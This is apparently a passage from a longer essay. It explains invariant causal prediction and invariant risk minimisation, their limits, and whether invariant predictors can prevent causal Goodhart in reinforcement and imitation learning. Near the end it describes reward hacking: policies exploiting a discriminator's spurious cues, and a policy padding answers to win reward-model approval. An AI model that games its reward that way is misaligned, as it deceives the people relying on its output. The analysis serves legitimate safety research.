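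Suppose a researcher compares harvests in several regions, and only two subsets pass: rainfall with fertiliser, and rainfall with soil quality. The method then reports rainfall alone, because the data do not show whether fertiliser or soil quality is the other cause.

If each test has an error rate of at most α, the true set of causes passes with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, it contains every input common to all the passing subsets, and these are the only inputs the method reports. So with probability at least 1 − α, every reported input is a direct cause. The method may also report no inputs, as it does when the data come from a single environment, because it has no other environment to compare.

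Peters and colleagues tried the method on experiments in which biologists had disabled genes one at a time. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in these experiments than in ordinary observations, so the empty set of predictors failed the test. After they accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant. YPL273W is therefore a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity, although the method would report it only if every subset that passed the test included it.

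Researchers do not need to know which variables the interventions affected, as long as none acted on Y itself. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to reinforcement learning. The method does not suit images, because the number of subsets doubles with every extra input. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, and a photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixels. The causes that matter are also things in the scene, not individual pixels.

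### A cause, an effect and changing noise

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, set out to overcome these limits. They explain the problem with three equations:

X₁ ← Gaussian(0, σ²)

Y ← X₁ + Gaussian(0, σ²)

X₂ ← Y + Gaussian(0, 1)

So X₁ is a cause of the target Y, and X₂ is an effect of it. The variance σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The best linear predictions of Y are as follows:

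| Inputs used | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 | Mean squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| Both | 0.091 on X₁, 0.909 on X₂ | 0.048 on X₁, 0.952 on X₂ | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the rule based on the cause, X₁, has the same weight in both environments, but it is by far the least accurate. With equal amounts of data from each environment, ERM puts a weight of 0.94 on the effect, X₂, and 0.06 on the cause. That works well as long as X₂ keeps following Y. If somebody sets X₂ to 1,000, the ERM prediction is wrong by more than 900, while the rule based on X₁ is as accurate as before.

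Minimising the error of the worst environment does not help either. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that this amounts to minimising some weighted average of the errors in the training environments, and here minimising any such average produces a rule that relies more on the effect than on the cause. Invariant causal prediction also fails, because it requires the noise in Y to be the same in every environment. The errors of the X₁ rule have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the test rejects even the true cause.

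### The objective and the penalty

IRM relaxes that requirement. The best prediction has to be the same in every environment, but the errors may vary in size. The network consists of a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. With R<sup>e</sup> as the average error in environment e, the aim is to

minimise Σ<sub>e</sub> R<sup>e</sup>(w ∘ Φ), where w is an optimal classifier on top of Φ in every training environment

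The condition holds if, with Φ fixed, the same classifier w is optimal in every environment. With the usual loss functions, this means that E[Y | Φ(X) = h], the average value of Y for given features h, does not depend on the environment. In the example above, a rule that ignores its input also meets the condition, which is why the objective also minimises the error.

This problem is hard to solve, because checking the condition for each environment is an optimisation problem in itself. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1, which minimises

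Σ<sub>e</sub> [ R<sup>e</sup>(Φ) + λ · ‖∇<sub>w|w=1</sub> R<sup>e</sup>(w · Φ)‖² ]

Here Φ gives the prediction, and w is a dummy multiplier on that prediction, fixed at 1. The first term is the ordinary training error, so IRMv1 with λ = 0 is the same as ERM. The second term is the invariance penalty. The gradient inside it measures how quickly the error in an environment would change if w moved slightly away from 1. If the gradient is zero, no such rescaling would improve the predictions in that environment. λ determines how much accuracy the training gives up to reduce the penalty.

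A more obvious penalty would be the distance between w and each environment's best classifier, but this distance grows as the network comes closer to the right answer, which is to ignore X₂. If Φ shrinks X₂ almost to nothing, the best classifiers multiply it back up by a huge factor. The distance falls to zero only when the network ignores X₂ completely.

The gradient penalty works well in the example. For any rule aX₁ + bX₂, the gradient is proportional to

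σ²[(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b²

This can be zero for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if b = 0, which leaves a = 1 (predicting from the cause) or a = 0 (always predicting zero). Predicting from the cause has the lower error, so a strict enough penalty leads to the right rule. But the total error over both environments is 30 for the causal rule and 1.9 for the ERM rule, so the ERM rule scores better overall until λ exceeds about 41.

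Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on larger versions of this problem, with ten causes and ten effects. In some versions they added a hidden common cause or scrambled the inputs. IRMv1 recovered the true weights more accurately than ERM, usually by orders of magnitude, and more accurately than invariant causal prediction, which rejected too many real causes.

But the result depends on the size of those weights. In *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, Xiao and Madhyastha (2021) compared IRMv1 with ERM on four similar problems. IRMv1 beat ERM on all four when they drew the true weights from a Gaussian with a scale of 0.35, but lost on all four when the scale was 0.1. They suggest that IRMv1 does well when the true weights are close to the dummy value of 1, which a user could not know beforehand.

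### Coloured digits

The standard demonstration of IRM is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a collection of grey images of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped 25 percent of the labels at random. Next they paired each resulting label with a colour, red or green, and coloured the images to match, with exceptions. The colour disagreed with the label in 20 percent of the images in one training environment, 10 percent in the other, and 90 percent in the test environment.

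| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on the digit | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

Because some labels were flipped, a network that read every digit perfectly would be right only 75 percent of the time. Colour matches the label in 85 percent of the training images, so ERM relies on it and does far worse than guessing when the colours reverse. The ERM network scored above 85 percent in training, which no rule based on digit and colour could do, so it must also have memorised some images. IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher in the test environment, close to that of the network that never saw any colour.

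Unlike group DRO, IRM does not need a label for the misleading feature, only a label for the environment each image came from. Colour predicts the label well in both training environments. The only sign that it is misleading is that its accuracy differs between them, at 80 percent in one and 90 percent in the other.

The comparison was not quite fair to ERM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the training settings for ERM arbitrarily, but for IRM tried random settings and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment.

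### How many environments does it take?

Both examples have two training environments and only one misleading feature, the effect X₂ or the colour. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear problems, IRM finds a rule that is invariant everywhere if there are enough training environments and they differ sufficiently. The number they required grows with the number of inputs, which they considered pessimistic because two environments had often been enough in their experiments.

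In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label. Other features, which they call environmental, have an average value for each label that varies between environments. They found that if the observed data are a linear mixture of all these features, the best solution to the IRM problem is the right one only if there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, a rule that uses environmental features can satisfy the invariance condition exactly and have a lower training error than the right one.

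The proof works by counting equations. Let μ<sub>e</sub> be the vector of averages of the environmental features in environment e, and σ<sub>e</sub>² their variance. Rosenfeld and colleagues look for a weighted combination p of these features such that

p · μ<sub>e</sub> = σ<sub>e</sub>² · c for every training environment e

where c is the same constant each time. If this holds, the best way to predict the label from the combination is the same in every training environment, even though each feature in it is unreliable. There is one equation for each environment and one unknown weight for each feature. As long as there are at least as many features as environments, and the vectors μ<sub>e</sub> are linearly independent, a solution exists. For example, with three countries' worth of photographs, some mixture of background, brightness and camera type could look perfectly stable and then fail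 in a fourth country.

The nonlinear case is worse, and Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a guarantee for it. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only the invariant features for inputs close to those of the training environments and behaves like ERM everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny because hardly any training inputs lie outside those regions. With 100 environmental features, one such predictor departs from the invariant rule on at most about four training inputs in a million. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like ERM on nearly every input, and if the environmental features' correlations with the label also reverse there, it gets almost everything wrong. This proves that a very good IRM score does not guarantee invariance, but it does not show that gradient descent would find such a contrived predictor.

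Kamath and colleagues proved a more hopeful result for a simpler case. If the inputs can take only finitely many values, and the environments vary smoothly enough, almost any two environments suffice to identify every rule that is invariant across the full set of environments. For continuous inputs, like those in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, their proof requires a continuous range of environments.

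These results also assume unlimited data. In a finite sample, chance differences between environments make it very likely that no useful rule is exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues took three environments like those of Colored MNIST and changed the frequencies by at most half a percentage point, as sampling might. A perfectly strict penalty then led to a rule that ignores its input. In practice, training therefore has to tolerate small violations, and the predictor that Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed commits only small ones.

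### Why a zero penalty does not guarantee invariance

Another weakness of IRMv1 is that, even with unlimited data, its penalty can be zero for a predictor that is not invariant. The penalty is zero whenever rescaling all the predictions together would not reduce the loss, but invariance requires each prediction to be right on average in every environment.

To show the difference, Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour, with labels of −1 and 1. With the original 25 percent label noise, a strict IRMv1 penalty leads to a rule that uses only the digit. They then lowered the label noise to 10 percent and made the colour disagree with the label in 20 percent of cases in one training environment and 25 percent in the other. The digit then predicts the label better than the colour does, even in training, so the problem looks easier.

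The invariant rule predicts 0.8 or −0.8 depending on the digit. But with a strict penalty, IRMv1 produces a rule that follows the digit with a strength of 0.96 when the colour agrees with it and 0.29 when the colour disagrees. The table gives half the mean squared error of each rule.

| How often colour and label disagree | ERM | Invariant rule | Strict IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
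| 25% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 90% (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Strict IRMv1 relies on the colour even more than ERM does. Its rule incurs no penalty because the errors in its predictions cancel. In the first training environment, the label averages 0.95 when the digit and the colour both point to 1, and 0.38 when only the digit does. The rule predicts 0.96 and 0.29, which is slightly too high in the first, common case and too low in the second, rare one, so multiplying both predictions by the same number would not improve the fit. The errors also cancel in the second training environment, where the averages are 0.93 and 0.50.

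Adding more environments in which the colour disagrees with the label less than 28 percent of the time does not help, because the rule stays the same however many are added.

The practical damage is smaller than the table suggests. All three rules choose the label that the digit indicates, so they differ only in the confidence they assign to it. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured images with these new frequencies, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM in the test environment. On the original frequencies, it did much better than ERM.

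### Comparison with well-tuned ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, later tested it against ordinary training in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They compared nine methods on seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST, in a testbed called DomainBed. For each dataset, they trained on all the environments but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each environment. In all, they trained 45,900 networks.

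Every method has settings to choose, such as λ in IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared choosing them by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, on a held-out training environment, and on images from the test environment. They do not consider the last option valid because those images would not be available in practice.

| Data used to choose the settings | Colored MNIST: ERM | Colored MNIST: IRM | All seven: ERM | All seven: IRM | All seven: best method |
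|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| A held-out training environment | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

No method beat ERM's overall average by more than one point, regardless of how the settings were chosen. IRM's small lead in the bottom row comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM was nearly two points ahead.

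Even on Colored MNIST, IRM had a clear advantage only when researchers used data from the test environment to choose the settings. Networks that use colour do better on held-out images from the training environments, so choosing settings by that accuracy favours networks that fail when the colours reverse. The held-out loss in de Haan and colleagues' Pong experiment was misleading in the same way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a way to choose its settings is incomplete. Kamath and colleagues wrote a year later that there was still no principled way to choose λ.

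ERM also did better than it had in earlier comparisons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to larger networks, careful tuning and data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the images. They describe augmentation as a way of removing features. Turning some photographs grey, for example, makes colour a less useful cue. But somebody has to guess which features to remove, whereas IRM is supposed to discover them. *ERM++* (2023) reports that ordinary training, with additional tuning, outperformed all the recent specialised methods on DomainBed.

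### Do causal features travel better?

IRM could fail because it finds causal features poorly, even if those are the right features to use. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested whether they are the right features. They took 16 prediction tasks from tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several domains, so they could train a model in one and test it in another. For each task, they picked out the features that influence the target and compared models that used only these with models that used every feature.

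Nastl and Hardt found that, in every task, models with all the features were more accurate than models with only the causal ones, both in the original domain and in the new one. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when the domain changed. Special methods for causal learning did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal features. Algorithms for discovering causes either failed to run or chose features that worked no better than the hand-picked ones. The results held when Nastl and Hardt allowed for mistakes in deciding which features were causal.

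In the example with X₁ and X₂, the ERM rule relies almost entirely on the effect and has an error of about 0.9, compared with 10 or 20 for the causal rule. If only σ² changed, it would have to fall below 0.88 before the causal rule did better. If only the noise in the effect changed, its variance would have to grow more than elevenfold. A correlate can therefore become much less reliable and still be worth using. The causal rule is the safest choice if any intervention is possible, but ordinary differences, such as those between two regions, may never come close to the worst case.

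### Were these the right tests?

Defenders of invariance reply that the usual benchmarks lack the kind of shift it was designed for. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raise this doubt about their own datasets. In all of them except Colored MNIST, changing the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to their labels, as when a dog is drawn as a cartoon instead of photographed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question whether a network trained on photographs should be expected to recognise cartoons, since anyone who needed this could label a few cartoons. They suggest using medical images from different hospitals or driving data from different cities.

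Arjovsky and colleagues made a similar point before DomainBed existed, so it is not just an excuse for poor results. Their paper ends with a conversation between two invented students about why ERM works so well. People usually label images by looking at them, in much the same way everywhere, so the relation between image and label is often stable. The students expect invariance to help more when the label comes from a source other than the image, as when an X-ray is labelled with the result of a biopsy.

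A second reply is that average accuracy can hide a severe failure in one environment, which is what invariance is meant to prevent. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a later invariance method that was only competitive in average accuracy but beat all the other methods tested in the worst environment. Choosing its settings by a measure of statistical independence also worked better than choosing them by validation accuracy, which suggests that the selection problem may be solvable.

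The argument about benchmarks explains why IRM has no advantage on cartoons and sketches, but not all of its weak results. Colored MNIST contains the kind of shift IRM is designed to handle, and IRM still needed data from the test environment there. Xiao and Madhyastha also cite WILDS, a benchmark of distribution shifts from real applications, on which neither IRM nor group DRO consistently outperformed ERM.

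*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) responds differently to Nastl and Hardt's findings. It argues that models using all the features did better than those using only causal ones because some non-causal features are stable across domains. It adds that the relation between several supposedly causal features and the target changed from one domain to another. If so, the assumptions behind causal prediction did not hold in these datasets, and Nastl and Hardt's study leaves open whether causal features generalise better when those assumptions hold.

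This is a fair defence of the theory, and it is consistent with how IRM selects features. IRM can keep a feature that is an effect of the target, as long as the relation between them is the same in every training environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues make the same point about their model, in which the direction of causation between the label and the invariant features does not matter. Comparing causal features with all features therefore tests the choice of features by causal role, and tests IRM only indirectly.

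The defence is weaker as practical advice. Choosing features because they are causes doesn't guarantee that their relation to the target will be stable. Checking this requires labelled data from several domains, and the check may be unreliable with small samples. New work in 2026, including *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, examined whether invariance is still useful under those conditions.

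## Would an invariant predictor stop causal Goodhart?

Most tests of IRM measure whether a predictor trained in some environments also works in others. To prevent causal Goodhart, a predictor must keep working when someone intervenes on the quantities it uses. Invariance can achieve this only if the training environments already include that kind of intervention or something with the same effect.

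### Relations that survive a change of policy

Economists faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In 1944 Trygve Haavelmo argued that economics should look for autonomous relations, which continue to hold when other parts of the system change. He compared the economy to a car. Tests on a flat, dry road can show exactly how a car's top speed depends on the pressure on the accelerator, but this relation may fail if any part of the car changes. The laws of thermodynamics are far more autonomous, because they apply to the engine whatever happens to the rest of the car.

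Haavelmo also gave an example that fits the later definition of causal Goodhart. Suppose lending sometimes exceeds saving. This pushes prices up, and the banks respond by raising interest rates to protect their cash. In the records, prices and interest rates then rise together. But if a government tried to lower prices by making the banks cut their rates, it would encourage more borrowing and push prices up. The relation in the records existed only because the banks followed a certain rule, which the government's order replaces.

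Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), made a similar objection to the models that economists used to compare policies. These models predict the next state of the economy, y, from its current state, the policy x and random shocks ε:

y<sub>t+1</sub> = F(y<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>, θ, ε<sub>t</sub>)

The numbers θ describe people's behaviour, such as how much of their income they spend. Economists estimated θ from past data and held it fixed while they compared policies. Lucas objected that how people behave depends on what they expect to happen, so a new policy may change θ as well as x.

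Household spending was one of his examples. Suppose that people spend a fraction k of any income they expect to last, and that their spending doesn't respond to temporary ups and downs. In past data, an extra pound of income then goes with extra spending of

k · Var(lasting income) / [Var(lasting income) + Var(temporary income)]

If k is 0.9 and the two kinds of income vary equally, that is 45 pence. An economist could forecast spending with this figure for years. But if the government announces a permanent tax cut, people will spend 90 pence of every extra pound. Lucas concluded that accurate short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy.

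Invariance methods look for autonomous relations in data. Peters and colleagues connect their central assumption to Haavelmo's idea of autonomy. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) credits Haavelmo with the insight that a relation based on causes is invariant, and says that nobody pursued the reverse idea of using invariance to find causes until Peters and colleagues did.

This suggests a simple argument that invariance would stop causal Goodhart. If a predictor uses only the causes of the goal, then changing anything else doesn't affect its prediction, so an optimiser gains nothing by doing so. For example, if Ashton's dog could base its forecast on the air pressure alone, it would have no reason to press the barometer's button. Bühlmann also shows that, in linear models, the rule based on causes has the smallest worst-case error over all environments that leave the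 goal's own mechanism intact, however strongly they disturb the inputs. Pressing the button is a disturbance of this kind.

However, the simplest version of this result assumes that no hidden variable influences both the inputs and the goal. Air pressure is such a variable in the barometer problem.

### The relation must hold under the optimiser's own action

Bühlmann distinguishes the environments in a dataset from the much larger set in which people will use the predictor. For example, a researcher might have data from ten countries and want predictions for every country. The worst-case result applies to the larger set, but a statistical test can only check the environments in the data.

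To rule out causal Goodhart, the larger set has to include the world as it will be once somebody starts optimising the predictor's output. An invariance test checks whether

P(goal | proxy) is the same in every training environment

but someone who plans to set the proxy needs to know whether

P(goal | do(proxy)) = P(goal | proxy)

The first condition does not imply the second. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) points out that a model may be invariant to some changes and not to others, so a claim of invariance means little unless it specifies which changes it covers. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) describes a training method whose predictors should stay reliable under shifts in the same "direction" as the differences among the training environments. If those environments differ in a hidden variable, the predictor should cope with further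 changes in that variable. The method does not protect against kinds of change that never occurred in training.

### The barometer in several towns

The barometer example shows how much the choice of environments matters. Suppose a researcher collects barometer readings and weather records from several towns, where both depend on air pressure as they do in Ashton's first experiment.

| Town | Sun after a high reading | Sun after a low reading | Sun overall |
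|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure high 50% of the time, no presses | 82% | 18% | 50% |
| Pressure high 80% of the time, no presses | 88% | 35% | 74% |
| Pressure high 50% of the time, random presses half the time | 61% | 18% | 50% |
| Pressure high 50% of the time, constant presses | 50% | (no low readings) | 50% |

If the towns differ only in ways unrelated to pressure, such as their architecture, they all match the top row. The barometer then passes the invariance test, however many towns the researcher adds. A dog that plans with this forecast will press the button after a low reading, expecting to gain 4.12 points, but will lose 1 point on average. It makes the same mistake as Ashton's DQN, even though its forecast is invariant across the towns.

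Adding a town with more high pressure makes a strict test reject the barometer for a reason unrelated to the button. A high reading there means sun 88 percent of the time, which differs from the rate in the other town. Yet the barometer is useful in both towns. In either one, a dog that had to leave at once should go without a coat after a high reading and take one after a low reading. Ignoring the barometer also fails the test, because the sun shines 74 percent of the time in one town and 50 percent in the other. Only the air pressure has a fixed relation to the weather, and the dog cannot observe it.

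The town with random presses gives the researcher what they need. In 100 periods there, the 50 presses produce 50 high readings, and sun follows 25 of them. The other 50 periods produce 25 natural high readings, and sun follows 20.5 of those on average. In total, sun follows 45.5 of the 75 high readings, or 61 percent, compared with 82 percent in an ordinary town. So how well a high reading predicts sun depends on what caused the reading.

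A few accidental presses would be much harder to detect. If somebody pressed the button in only one period in 100, sun would follow 81.4 percent of high readings instead of 82 percent. The researcher would need tens of thousands of high readings from each town to be reasonably sure that the rates differed.

Detecting the problem does not solve it. If the records don't show when somebody pressed the button, a strictly invariant forecast can't depend on the barometer, so it must give a 50 percent chance of sun every day. The dog's best option is then to leave at once without a coat, for an average of 0 points. The dog that always pressed after a low reading earned 2.06, and a dog that used the barometer only to decide whether to take a coat would earn 3.48. Strict invariance would stop the dog from pressing the button, but it would leave the dog worse off than if it had pressed.

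The solution is to record the presses as well. Sun follows 82 percent of natural high readings and 50 percent of forced ones, and both figures stay the same however often people press. A forecast that uses the reading and the record of presses is therefore invariant across the towns where pressure is high half the time. The dog can go on trusting natural readings and has no reason to force one. If the data contained no presses, this extra input would be useless, because there would be no forced readings to fit the forecast to.

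So the training environments must contain the manipulation or something like it, where something other than the air pressure sometimes determines the reading. A faulty barometer that sticks on "high" at random would produce the same records as the presses of a dog that wants sunshine.

### Invariant policies when actions do not change the inputs

*Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal version of this condition for contextual bandits. In a contextual bandit, an agent observes some features, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the action does not affect the next case. One application is choosing the dose of a drug, where the features describe the patient, the hidden variables are genetic, and the environments are continents.

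Their simplest example has one hidden variable, U, and two observed features:

X₁ = γ<sub>e</sub>U + noise

X₂ = α<sub>e</sub> + noise

The reward is β₁X₂ + U for one action and β₂X₂ − U for the other, plus noise in both cases. The right choice depends partly on U, and X₁ contains information about U. If γ<sub>e</sub> is 1 in training, a high X₁ favours the first action there, but if γ<sub>e</sub> is −1 where doctors use the policy, a high X₁ favours the second, and a policy that relies on X₁ does harm. A policy that uses only X₂ avoids that harm.

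Saengkyongam and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the best invariant policy also has the best worst-case reward of all policies. One assumption is that every environment has a counterpart, called a confounding removing environment, with the same distribution of features but in which unreliable features such as X₁ no longer depend on the hidden variables. In the barometer example, this would be a town where somebody set the reading by tossing a coin. If such a town is possible, a policy that relies on the barometer cannot be safe in the worst case. To find the invariant policies from data, they also assume that the observed environments vary enough that any invariance among them holds in every environment.

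They also found that testing for invariance with old records can mislead. Suppose the doctors who produced the records used X₁ to choose the dose. Their choices made the rewards vary with X₁, so the average reward for a given X₂ may differ between continents even though X₂ is reliable. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore resample the records to imitate the policy they want to test. This deals with part of Lucas's objection, because it tests the relation under the new policy instead of the old one.

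Saengkyongam and colleagues proved that when the agent can observe every relevant variable, ordinary training on the pooled data gives the best worst-case policy, so invariance is unnecessary. Spencer and colleagues argued something close to this about imitation.

The only error the agent can make in this setting is to condition on a correlate. It cannot manipulate one, because its action affects the reward but never the features. The guarantee covers patients whose features differ from those in the records, but not patients who change their features to get a particular dose.

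### Invariant policies when actions have lasting effects

Zhang and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, where actions do affect later observations. They assumed the environments share the same underlying states, dynamics and rewards, and differ only in what the agent observes. For example, changing the wallpaper in a kitchen changes what a dishwashing robot sees but not how its task works.

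A policy needs more than the direct causes of its current reward because it has to plan ahead. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but predicting later rewards also requires their velocities. Zhang and colleagues therefore apply invariant causal prediction repeatedly. They look first for the causes of the reward, then for the causes of those causes, and keep all the variables they find.

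They tested this on a problem with three visible variables, in which the third is a noisy copy of the second's previous value and affects nothing. The three training environments differed in the noise affecting each variable. In the test environments, they intervened to set the third variable to new values. The method had discarded that variable, so its predictions remained accurate, while an ordinary linear model had given it some weight and made large errors.

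This protects against an intervention on a correlate. A planner using the invariant model would predict no benefit from changing the third variable, although Zhang and colleagues measured only prediction accuracy and did not test a planner. But in their tests every variable was visible, and the training environments had already disturbed the third one.

For images, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to separate what the environments share from what is specific to each. They trained an adversarial classifier to identify the environment from the shared part, and trained the network to make that classifier fail. The training data showed a simulated running robot against two background colours, and the test data used two others. The network predicted the robot's movements better than a model trained on the pooled data. IRM's error started much higher and fell very slowly, and they found IRM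 very hard to tune.

They also trained a policy to swing up a pole on a cart. Its input included the true values with some noise added, along with misleading noiseless copies multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other. The lack of noise encouraged reliance on the copies. When the factor changed to 3, the invariant policy lost much less performance than a policy trained on the pooled data or one trained with the IRM penalty.

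Both tests measure protection against conditioning on a correlate. Neither policy could manipulate the misleading input, because the robot cannot change the background and the cart cannot change a copied value without also changing the original.

### Invariant imitation

Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, applied a similar approach to fixed recordings of an expert. They assume that the expert's action depends on a state that works the same way in every environment, and that the other inputs are noise that behaves differently in each. Their network learns to separate the two, and the policy receives only the shared state. Another term in the training objective discourages actions that would lead to observations unlike the expert's.

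They tested the method on four control tasks and games, using recordings from two environments for each. In three of the tasks, they multiplied misleading copies of state variables by factors of 1 and 2 in training and by a random factor between −1 and 1 in testing. In the fourth, the game BeamRider, they rotated the training images 10 degrees to the left or right and kept the test images upright. Their method consistently earned more reward in the new environment than the existing methods. Adding the IRMv1 penalty to those methods generally didn't help and made training less stable.

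They also used intensive-care records to predict when doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. To each record they added an input that matched the doctors' decision with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.8 in the test environment. Ordinary behavioural cloning agreed with the doctors on 78.3 percent of test decisions, compared with 85.5 percent for the invariant method. Adding the IRMv1 penalty raised cloning to 79.1 percent but lowered the accuracy of the other three methods they tried it with, in some cases only slightly. The records were fixed, so no policy's decisions affected a patient.

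In principle, this method could stop a cloned driver from braking in response to its own brake light, because Bica and colleagues allow the noise variables to respond to the policy's actions. But they also require the training environments to come from interventions on those variables. Recordings from two cities would not be enough if every car had a working brake light and the drivers braked in similar ways, because the light would predict braking equally well in both. The data would have to include some cars with, say, broken or flickering lights. De Haan and colleagues did not need such recordings, because they could run the policy or ask the expert questions.

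Even then, the method would protect the clone only from conditioning on the wrong variable, since the clone does not brake in order to turn on the light.

### Invariance in a reward that the policy optimises

*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) is more relevant to manipulation. In adversarial imitation, a discriminator network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. If the discriminator relies on a correlate of expert behaviour, the policy can raise its reward by producing that correlate.

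They explain this with a classifier that tells cows from camels partly by the scenery. If its output guides a camera operator who chooses where to point the camera, the operator may end up filming scenery with no animals in it. A static classifier with the same shortcut would only mislabel some pictures.

Ovinnikov and Buhmann added the IRMv1 penalty to the discriminator's training. The environments can be different experts or stored behaviour from earlier versions of the policy. Earlier versions are promising because they were trained to raise the discriminator's score, so their stored behaviour may include the manipulation that the discriminator needs to learn about.

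They tested two adversarial methods, GAIL and AIRL, on simulated robots that learn to walk or run. The table shows the true reward for policies trained with SAC, an algorithm that stores and reuses the behaviour of earlier policies.

| Robot | GAIL | GAIL with penalty | AIRL | AIRL with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,163 | 4,291 | 361 | 2,010 |
| HalfCheetah | 942 | 2,353 | 2,667 | 3,450 |
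| Hopper | 3,080 | 3,316 | 3,581 | 3,771 |
| Walker2d | 3,129 | 3,705 | 2,356 | 4,213 |

The penalty raised the average reward in all eight comparisons, and in another eight with PPO, which learns only from its current policy's behaviour. Some of these gains are uncertain, such as Ant's, where the average of 2,010 has a reported spread of 2,171. But these averages measure the true reward, not the discriminator's scores, so the penalty did help policies that were optimising a learned reward.

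It is less clear that invariance was the reason. In a simpler navigation task, Ovinnikov and Buhmann varied the strength of the penalty and the number of discriminator updates. They report a consistent benefit, but the penalty beat ordinary training in only 16 of 32 comparisons. They had deliberately made the experts differ in this task, so an effect of invariance should have been easiest to see here. On HalfCheetah with GAIL and PPO, a different penalty, unrelated to environments, also did much better, at 4,118 compared with 2,788.

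Ovinnikov and Buhmann write that IRMv1 doesn't need environments to be explicitly specified, but Arjovsky and colleagues calculate the penalty separately for each environment. On pooled data, the penalty can be zero for a discriminator that relies heavily on a spurious feature, as long as its confidence is scaled correctly. Any benefit would then come from making the discriminator less overconfident, which is known to help adversarial training. Ovinnikov and Buhmann's experiments did not identify a correlate that policies exploited without the penalty but not with it, and they say that the link between spurious correlations and reward hacking still needs to be established.

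### Limits that better environments may not remove

Even if an invariance method finds a true cause of the goal, an optimiser can still push that cause too far. Fertiliser, for instance, increases harvests only up to a point. Imagine that x bags of fertiliser change a field's yield by 10x − x², and that farmers in every region use between 0 and 2 bags, with all amounts equally common. A straight line fits these data well and has the same slope in every region. It predicts a gain of about 97 from 12 bags, but the true result is a loss of 24.

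This is extremal Goodhart, because the fields that already receive 12 bags do just as badly as those where somebody adds them. The mechanism has not changed, but the model learned only part of it. Saengkyongam and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all feature values can occur in every environment, so their policies never have to extrapolate. That assumption is hard to satisfy when an optimiser searches for the highest predicted value, because the search strongly tends to leave the range of the data.

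The other limit is the prediction target. A reward model is trained to predict a person's judgement, which is only a proxy for quality. Suppose that people in five countries all prefer longer answers, even when the extra text adds nothing. Length is then a cause of their judgement. If a researcher padded answers at random, approval would rise as predicted, so including this manipulation in the training data would not expose any error. An invariant reward model should therefore keep using length, and a policy that pads its answers will gain approval without improving them.

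Invariance might help if the judges differed. If only some had time to check the answers, the effect of length would vary between the groups, and the method could reject length as a predictor. But groups of judges who respond differently to the same answer violate the standard assumption, stated in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), that no environment changes the equation that produces the target. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* suggests that a predictor can sometimes handle shifts in the target too, if they occur in training.

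Comparing judges or experts cannot reveal a fault they all share. Bica and colleagues warn that their method can do harm if the expert's policy is flawed. If every hospital in the records put patients on ventilators too late, a policy that learned what the hospitals had in common would also learn to wait too long.

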